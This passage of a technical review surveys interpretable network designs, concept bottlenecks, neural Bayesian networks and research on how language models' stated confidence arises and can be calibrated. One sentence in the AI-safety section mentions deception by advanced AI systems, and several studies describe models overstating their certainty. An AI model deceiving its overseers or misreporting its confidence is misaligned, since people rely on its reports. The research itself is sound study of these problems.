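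The number of weights also only partly indicates how easy a network is to read. Five connections that pass through hidden units can be harder to read than five direct connections to the output, because the effect of one input may depend on the others, whereas each direct connection has a fixed effect. For the digits, Høyheim and colleagues instead display the pixels that the network uses. The network for the digit 6 mostly ignores the edges of the image, which is reassuring, but the picture doesn't show how the network combines the remaining pixels.

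Høyheim and colleagues also explain single predictions, using the slopes that any ReLU network has, sparse or not, with intervals from the sampled weights. The networks in the table used smooth units, which this method doesn't cover, so they trained separate ReLU networks for their examples. On the linear artificial data, three cases had the same slopes, as they should. On data about the age of abalones, the slope for one of the measurements of the animals' weight changed from case to case.

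Active paths are undefined for convolutional and transformer layers, so none of this extends to them. The version that scored 75.1% on facial expressions therefore lost the readable structure the design was meant to provide.

### Concepts with probabilities

A sparse network of pixels still has inputs that mean little on their own. A *concept bottleneck* adds a layer of quantities that people have names for. It trains a detector $g_k$ for each of $m$ named concepts and a second model $h$ that predicts the outcome from them:

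$$\hat{y} = h\big(g_1(x), \dots, g_m(x)\big) .$$

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) uses melanoma as an example. The detectors look for dots and streaks in a photograph of the skin, and the second model turns the results into a prediction. A clinician can check whether the streaks are there and whether they raise the predicted risk. The researchers point out that the same design describes software in which a language model answers fixed questions about a case and a rule turns the answers into a decision.

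The detectors are usually ordinary neural networks, so the clinician can check a detector's answer but can't see how the detector reached it. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) notes that the second step may be a linear layer or another black-box network.

A clinician who thinks a detector is wrong can correct its output, and $h$ then recalculates the prediction. The effect of the correction depends on whether the model represents how the concepts are related. Suppose the rule is to refer a patient if both dots and streaks are present, and the detectors give each a probability of 50%. If the model treats the concepts as independent, the probability of referral is 25%, and confirming the streaks raises it to 50%. If dots and streaks always occur together, the correct figures are 50% and 100%. A separate probability for each concept can't distinguish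 these cases, so the model needs a joint distribution.

Stochastic concept bottlenecks give the concepts' scores a multivariate normal distribution, as *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains. If two scores have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, learning that one is $\delta$ higher than expected raises the expected value of the other by $\rho\delta$, so one correction can fix several related mistakes. The same paper cites a method for selecting which concepts to correct that halved the prediction error after 12 corrections on average, compared with 43 when the concepts were chosen at random.

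Uncertainty about the concepts can guide the choice of which ones to correct. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) describes a model by Kim and colleagues (2023) that represents each concept by a distribution and passes the uncertainty on to the final prediction. On photographs of birds and other animals, uncertainty about a concept rose when something covered the relevant part of the picture. Predictions of more uncertain concepts were also less accurate, and correcting concepts in order of uncertainty worked better.

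*ReCBM* (2026) tests whether changing only the stated uncertainty can improve predictions. The experiment first reversed some confident, correct concept predictions and some uncertain, incorrect ones. It then set the uncertainty to 1 for predictions that were now wrong and 0 for those that were now right, leaving the predictions themselves unchanged. Both the concepts and the final predictions improved as it corrected more of the uncertainty values. This shows that the model uses the uncertainty, but the test is generous because a real model's uncertainty is never that accurate. If a concept is either present or absent, marking "present" as wrong reveals the answer.

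### Testing concept bottlenecks

Most evidence about concept bottlenecks comes from a few datasets. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers and found that 72 used the same collection of bird photographs, whose concept labels are noisy and partly missing. If a model does badly on such data, either its design or the labels could be the cause. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore built artificial tasks in which they control the true concepts and the rule that connects those concepts to the outcome.

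One task is to check whether a completed Sudoku is valid. The 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and the board is valid only if all 27 are true. If each detector is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the others, the chance of rejecting a valid board is

$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)^{27} .$$

With 99% accurate detectors, this comes to 24%. A conclusion drawn from reliable concepts can therefore be unreliable, and a user who sees 27 separate probabilities of 99% may not realise it.

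Corrections also take time, which comparisons of accuracy leave out. Skirzyński and colleagues measure the work a model saves as the share of cases it decides by itself minus the share of concepts that people had to check. In their illustration, a model that can decide 20% of cases alone decides 40% after people check the uncertain concepts. If people checked an average of two of the 27 concepts in each Sudoku, or 7%, the work saved would be 40% minus 7%, or 33%.

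### Information that leaks past the names

A concept bottleneck passes everything through named concepts so that they explain the prediction. In the design that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes, this isn't guaranteed, because each concept has its own continuous internal representation, which can carry much more information than a yes or a no.

Even a single probability can leak information. Suppose two patients have streaks, the first with a large lesion and the second with a small one, and training has led the detector to output 0.90 for large lesions and 0.80 for small ones. If the second model computes log-odds of $20(p - 0.85)$ from the detector's output $p$, the first patient's risk is 73% and the second's is 27%. Both patients have streaks, so the difference comes entirely from lesion size, which is not a named concept in the model. A clinician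 would probably read 0.80 as mild doubt about the streaks. If she then confirms that they are present, setting $p$ to 1, the second patient's risk jumps from 27% to 95%, although the detector's output already indicated that streaks were present.

One remedy is to give the second model only definite answers. It would compute a risk of 95% with streaks and almost zero without, then average the two, weighted by the detector's probabilities. The patients' risks would then be 86% and 76%. This greatly reduces the leak but doesn't remove it, because the size of the lesion still affects the probability. Rounding each probability to 0 or 1 would remove the leak here, but would also discard the model's uncertainty about the concepts. Giving each concept a mean and a variance adds another number that can carry unnamed information.

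### Graphs with neural networks inside

A concept bottleneck has only one layer of named quantities, while a Bayesian network (a graph of named variables, easily confused with a BNN) can have many. But the usual forms of Bayesian network are restrictive. Probability tables work only for variables with a few values, and the standard alternative for continuous variables assumes linear effects and normally distributed noise.

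*Neural Bayesian Networks for Modular and Scalable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Briglia, Mariani and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that keeps the graph but lets a neural network compute the distribution of any variable from those that point to it. The same graph can combine tables, linear formulas and neural networks. For example, someone who doubts the part of the model that predicts a driver's fatigue can inspect, retrain or replace it without changing the rest.

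How much someone can learn by inspecting a node depends on how many arrows point to it. If only hours of sleep point to fatigue, a plot can show everything the neural network has learned, as in a neural additive model. With five inputs, no plot can do this, and the network inside the node is as opaque as any other. A table isn't necessarily better, since a yes-or-no variable with five inputs of four values each needs 2,048 entries.

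Despite their name, these models aren't BNNs, because Briglia and colleagues fit each neural network by maximum likelihood, which produces one value for each weight. The distribution at a node describes variation in the outcome, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Having little training data for a node doesn't widen its distribution.

In their benchmark, the neural networks' error on artificial data with several peaks was between a third and 60% of the linear model's. The linear model's score on new data didn't change as the training set grew from 4,096 to 65,536 cases. But the neural networks exceeded the 20-minute training limit on graphs of 500 variables, and they were sometimes less accurate than other methods. On a small healthcare network, their error was 625, compared with 23 for a nearest-neighbour method. The benchmark didn't test whether people understand the models.

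The library also requires the user to supply the graph, and in the artificial tests that graph was correct. If a user leaves out the arrow from sleep to fatigue, the node for fatigue can't use sleep directly, however much data there is. An expert could notice the missing arrow, which is an advantage over a BNN, but only if they know it belongs there.

### What such hybrids might offer AI safety

AI safety researchers have hoped for a system in which a neural network handles perception and a graph of named variables handles abstract reasoning, so that people could read and control the reasoning. An unpublished master's thesis tried two minimal versions. Both were hard to train reliably and were not much more interpretable than an ordinary neural network. The people who tried them acknowledge that two designs are weak evidence against the whole idea.

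One researcher who had worked on Bayesian machine learning for more than two years came to see it as a hedge that would matter more if today's deep learning did not generalise well enough. The researcher thought that Bayesian methods have little to offer against deception by advanced AI systems, that fewer than 1% of alignment researchers should work on them, and that interpretability research is more promising.

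Yoshua Bengio and colleagues are more optimistic. In 2025 they proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories of the data, another would use them to answer questions, and both would represent their uncertainty explicitly. A person could inspect such a theory much as an expert inspects a graph, if it related quantities the person understands. But if neural networks generate the theories and judge their probability, that judgement has the same problem as a BNN's posterior. A reader could fully understand the leading theory and still be unable to check whether its probability should be 90% or 10%.

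## Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Ordinary training gives it one fixed value for each weight, so it has no posterior from which to sample networks whose predictions could differ. The epistemic part of the entropy formula for BNNs would always be zero for such a model, so researchers use other ways to estimate how far to rely on its answers.

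### Four readings of confidence

*Token probabilities* come directly from the prediction step. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product over its $T$ tokens,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) ,$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. This measures how predictable the wording is. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, point out that it depends on the length and phrasing of an answer as well as its reliability. Suppose a model gives "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" a probability of one third each. No wording gets more than 33%, although the model is certain of the answer.

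*Agreement among sampled answers* avoids this problem. The software asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. The three wordings form one group, so the uncertainty is zero. However, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time also gets an uncertainty of zero.

*Verbalised confidence* is a confidence level that the model writes in its output, such as "90% sure". The model generates these tokens as a likely continuation of the text, and the procedure doesn't tie the number to the answer's token probabilities or to how often the model would give the same answer if sampled again. A variant is to ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability of the token "True" as the confidence.

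A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a network's activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes) to predict whether an answer is right. Training one usually requires answers already marked right or wrong. The probe may rely on information in the activations that the model doesn't use when it writes.

Braun and colleagues tested methods of all these kinds on Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5-27B and Magistral Small, three models that write out their reasoning before answering. The table shows the percentage chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, averaged over the models and four sets of questions. A value of 50 is no better than guessing. The last column covers only comparisons between outputs of similar length.

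| Reading | Method | All outputs | Similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Average entropy of the next token | 67.3 | 65.9 |
| Agreement | Spread of ten answers over meanings | 67.8 | 66.0 |
| Self-assessment | Probability of "True" | 56.7 | 55.6 |
| Probe | Direction fitted to labelled examples | 68.8 | 63.3 |
| None, for comparison | Number of tokens written | 68.6 | 52.4 |

Counting tokens did about as well as the probe and slightly better than the other methods, because wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning. Asking the model about its own answer did worst.

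The best confidence measure also depends on the task. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, report that agreement and token entropy both scored 83 for Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions. For Gemma-3-12B on medical exam questions, token entropy scored 64 and agreement 51. The exam was multiple choice, so the model may have picked the same letter almost every time it answered a given question. Agreement would then not show how much probability the other letters had.

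### What raises a stated confidence

A probe can detect a pattern that accompanies confidence without causing it. To look for causes, researchers run a model twice with one difference between the runs, find the internal components that respond differently, and alter those components to see whether the output changes. The components are mostly attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which transform the information at each token.

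Zhao, He and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026). Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. In one example, the model gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", but he was a politician. Zhao and colleagues then repeated the rating step, changing only "architect" to "politician".

They measured the pull towards a high rating by comparing the raw scores $z_c$ that the model gives to the first tokens of six high ratings $\mathcal{H}$ (70 to 99) and six low ones $\mathcal{L}$ (0 to 30):

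$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{H}} z_c - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{L}} z_c .$$

Changes in $L$ correlated with changes in the stated number at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama. The researchers then took the wrong answers for which the swap sharply lowered $L$ and used a version of integrated gradients to score every connection between components.

In each network, removing the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of $L$. The important components were mostly in the middle and late layers, and eight of Qwen's top ten components were the same for all three sets of questions.

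To reduce overconfidence, Zhao and colleagues shifted the activation $h$ of each of the top ten components:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha v ,$$

where $v$ is the average difference between its activations with the original and the swapped answers, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. On questions about named people and things, the best $\alpha$ cut the calibration error from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. The gains were smaller on multiple-choice exam questions (0.281 to 0.188 and 0.171 to 0.074). A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, improved from 0.647 to 0.068 on the first set.

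Well-calibrated ratings may still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, as in the earlier cancer-screening example. The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), reflects both calibration and separation. When Zhao and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.6 for Llama, the calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.020, but the Brier score rose from 0.146 to 0.161. The ratings probably became better calibrated but less informative. For comparison, a model that stated 20% for every answer would score 0.16 if a fifth of its answers were right.

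Platt scaling, a simple correction of the output, also calibrated better than the intervention. It uses answers already marked right or wrong to fit an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence into a new probability. Its error was lower in all four comparisons, for example 0.016 compared with 0.103 for Qwen on questions from Google searches. Zhao and colleagues don't claim to beat such methods and treat the intervention mainly as evidence about the cause.

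That evidence needs careful interpretation because the components don't detect errors. In Qwen, replacing "architect" with the correct answer, "politician", lowered $L$ by 8.5 on average. A plausible wrong answer such as "priest" lowered it by 7.7, and an unrelated phrase such as "board game" lowered it by 8.7. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's confidence is in what it said, whether or not it is true. The components may be responding to whether the answer is the one the model would have written. If so, stated confidence would partly reflect token probabilities after all.

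The ten components also don't explain every case. For wrong answers where the correct replacement raised confidence, the same search produced a completely different top ten. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they found one part of a larger system, and leave open whether training on human preferences created it.

### Certainty as the default

People also express uncertainty in words or by declining to answer. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) compares both with numerical scores in Qwen3-4B, using 450 short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil is in the blue box, but if it rules out only white, the pencil *might* be there.

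On the 300 puzzles without a definite answer, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a score from 1 to 5. The 80% figure may be somewhat too high, because the model was asked for its confidence in the answer to a yes-or-no question, and a 5 could mean it was certain that the story doesn't settle the question.

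Mazzaccara and colleagues then used transcoders to look for the features responsible. A transcoder is a second model trained to imitate an MLP block with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers ranked features by how much their activation differed between certain and uncertain puzzles, and by how strongly they pushed the next token towards words like "is" or words like "might".

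Switching off the top 20 uncertainty features reduced correct hedging from 99% to 0%, while switching off the top 20 certainty features or random features had no effect. Mazzaccara and colleagues infer that certainty is the model's default, supported by many shared features, and that the model hedges only when a small group of features overrides that default. Overconfidence occurs when this group's effect is too weak to override it.

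Tripling the activation of the 20 uncertainty features corrected most errors in words but almost none in scores:

| Form of answer | Errors before | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging words | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

In the error cases, the score of 5 already had an average probability of 0.95, which may have been too high for the features to shift. But Zhao and colleagues changed numerical ratings in related models by altering components they had chosen for their effect on numbers. Hedging words and numerical ratings may therefore depend on partly different mechanisms, so explaining why a model writes "might" would not necessarily explain why it reports 90% confidence.

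Mazzaccara and colleagues applied the corrections only to answers they knew were wrong, so the corrections aren't a working remedy. In a separate test on everyday events, the boost also weakened justified statements, for example by changing "someone can start a fire" with kindling to "someone could start a fire". They note that they studied one model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and that other researchers have found less overconfidence in larger models and when reasoning is turned on. They also left out features that activate in one kind of puzzle but push towards the opposite kind of answer.

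### Training a model to report its uncertainty

Another approach is to reward honest confidence during training. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. A model that stated confidence $p$ received $2p - p^2$ if its answer was right and $-p^2$ if it was wrong. If the chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is

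$$q(2p - p^2) - (1-q)p^2 = 2pq - p^2 ,$$

which is highest at $p = q$. The best policy is therefore to state the true chance of being right, and the reward at that point, $q^2$, also rises with accuracy.

On factual questions, the calibration error fell from 0.383 before training to 0.049 afterwards, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 89% to 4%.

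The trained model also had a lower calibration error (0.036) than the best alternative Guo and colleagues tried, a form of temperature scaling (0.166). But temperature scaling may be a weak baseline. In its simplest form, it divides the log-odds of a confidence by a constant, so it can't bring a confidence of 90% below 50%, even if most answers are wrong. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on Llama, the error was 0.302 after temperature scaling and 0.008 after Platt scaling, which Guo and colleagues didn't include in their comparison.

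They also trained a model to write a marker word whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. If the answer has probability $q$ of being right, the expected reward is $7q - 2$ without the marker and $3.5q$ with it, so writing the marker earns more on average when $q$ is below 4/7, or about 57%. A user needs to know this threshold, because different rewards would teach the model to write the marker at a different level of doubt.

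After marker training, average accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%. But the average share of responses that ended with a proper answer line, which the scoring relied on, also rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. Dividing average accuracy by this share gives about 30% correct among responses with a proper answer line before training and 29% after, so the gain may come entirely from formatting. The marker itself did become more useful, appearing in 59% of wrong responses, up from 38%.

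Guo and colleagues also compared activations before and after training. Confidence training barely changed the activations' overall geometry, which suggests that it taught the model to express information it already had. Marker training changed the later layers considerably. In a further experiment, they altered single activations, and they call the results suggestive rather than definitive. The work covers only factual questions and one type of marker.

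### How people respond to stated confidence

Training a model to state its confidence accurately helps only if people act on that stated confidence. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that people relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty. They also found that the human preference data used to train such models was biased against text that expressed uncertainty, which may be one reason the models rarely hedge.

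The wording of a hedge can affect how much people rely on an answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges like the one in the title made people agree with the system less and answer more accurately, though participants still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

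People also respond to features unrelated to the model's confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that participants overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers and trusted longer explanations more, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. In Braun and colleagues' data, longer outputs were more often wrong. Those outputs include reasoning that a user may not see, but a reader who takes length as a sign of care could be misled.

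### Two proposals from October 2026

Braun et al. and Komanduri et al. both build on the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee et al. introduced earlier in 2026. The lens estimates how a small change in one layer's activations alters the final layer, averaged over many texts. This gives every word in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, and pushing the activations in that direction makes the model more likely to output the word.

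Braun and colleagues' U-Space uses these directions to track uncertainty token by token, without requiring answers marked right or wrong. They sorted published lists of uncertain and certain words into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each category, they subtracted the average direction of the certain words from that of the uncertain words, then adjusted the four resulting directions to be at right angles. Projecting a token's activations onto these directions gives four coordinates.

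For a single score, they combine the coordinates at the end of the reasoning into an alignment $A$ and multiply it by the average token entropy $\bar{H}$:

$$S = A\,\bar{H} .$$

Without length matching, this method scored 71.1 on the measure in the earlier table, compared with 68.6 for counting tokens. The alignment alone scored 71.0, so token entropy added almost nothing. Among outputs of similar length, the method scored 69.2, about three points above the best established method. A hospital that only wants to catch wrong answers can use length, so the relevant gain is the 2.5 points over counting tokens. On Magistral, counting tokens did better (67.8 compared with 65.7).

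The token-by-token categories are harder to assess. When Qwen3.5 answered a question about whether Hamlet was left-handed and loved Ophelia, the token "specifies" counted as incompleteness, which makes sense because Shakespeare doesn't specify Hamlet's handedness. The final "her" counted as general uncertainty, for no obvious reason. The display shows each category as a share of the total, so every token gets a category even when there is little uncertainty. The alignment $A$ also ignores the projection's overall size, so activations that barely point into the space can score as highly as those that lie mostly within it.

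However, the directions do affect the output. Adding the ambiguity direction to part of the reasoning lowered the model's confidence in that part. The method worked equally well on the 77% of Gemma's reasoning texts that contained none of the listed uncertainty words, so it isn't just counting words of doubt.

Komanduri and colleagues measure how hard they have to push before the answer changes. They find the word that the lens reads out most often across the last ten layers and add its direction to the activations there, or subtract it. With $f(x)$ the original answer and $f^{\alpha}(x)$ the answer after a push of strength $\alpha$, the *causal robustness margin* is

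$$\alpha^*(x) = \min\{\,|\alpha| : f^{\alpha}(x) \text{ differs in meaning from } f(x)\,\} .$$

A value of 0.1 means the added vector was a tenth as long as the activation vector. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, the average margin was 0.151 for right answers and 0.047 for wrong ones.

On its own, the margin detected errors less well than token entropy in 11 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. Combining it with agreement among ten sampled answers improved all 15 scores, for example from 65 to 75 for Gemma on trivia. Combining it with token entropy helped in 11 cases but lowered the score for all three models on the medical exam. The main comparisons don't include answer length. The measurement also requires a lot of computation, since it can take up to 100 pushed answers per question.

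A wrong answer that repeats a misconception can also have a large margin. On questions designed to elicit common false beliefs, Llama's wrong answers had an average margin of 0.137, compared with 0.112 for its right answers to science questions.

Komanduri and colleagues also trained models on facts about selected people and things and measured the margin again. The margin rose from 0.040 to 0.072 for answers that Llama got right only after training, as expected if learning makes answers more stable. But Qwen's average margin rose almost as much for topics left out of training (0.016) as for those included (0.018), although its accuracy on the omitted topics barely changed. A larger margin therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the fact.

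### Bayesian adapters

A language model can also have a posterior over only some of its weights, such as its adapters. An adapter adds a product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix, $W + BA$. If the thin matrices have rank 8, a 768 × 768 adapter adds 12,288 new weights to the 589,824 frozen ones. As with other partly Bayesian models, the reported uncertainty leaves out any doubt about the frozen weights.

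In *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering*, Di Sipio (2025) used adapters to fine-tune BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on common-sense questions. The paper's introduction describes a posterior over the adapters and the final classification layer, but the experiment applies the Laplace approximation only to the final layer. When the model declined the questions it was least confident about, the Bayesian version was slightly more accurate on the rest. Calibration changed little.

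A posterior over only the final layer can't capture confusion that arises in earlier layers. If the frozen layers produce the same activations for two drug names, every sampled final layer produces the same output for both, so disagreement among the samples doesn't show that the model has mixed them up. The sampled weights are also no easier to interpret than those of any other Bayesian neural network.

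Braun and colleagues tested a related method, TokUR, which makes small random changes to a model's weights and measures how much its token predictions vary. It scored 69.6 on all outputs, the highest of the established methods, but only 60.2 among outputs of similar length. Much of its apparent advantage therefore came from output length, which anyone can measure by counting tokens.

### A better gauge or a readable part

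Decomposability requires each part of a model to have a meaning, and finding where confidence arises doesn't provide those meanings. Zhao and colleagues identified an MLP block in layer 30 that raises Qwen's ratings, but the block combines thousands of numbers and presumably does much else. The categories in U-Space have names, but Braun and colleagues chose them in advance. The causal robustness margin is a single number, so it is only a measurement.

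The uncertainty features in Qwen3-4B are the closest to a part of the model that a person can read, because their function can be described and removing them stops the model from hedging. A full account of the pencil puzzle would explain how the two boxes that remain possible activate the uncertainty features, and how those features lead to the word "might". Mazzaccara and colleagues have good evidence for the second step in one small model. They don't explain the first, which a person would need to check to know whether the doubt is justified.

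Even a complete account of that kind would explain only the model's report of its confidence. It could explain exactly why Qwen rated "architect" so highly without explaining why Qwen gave that answer.
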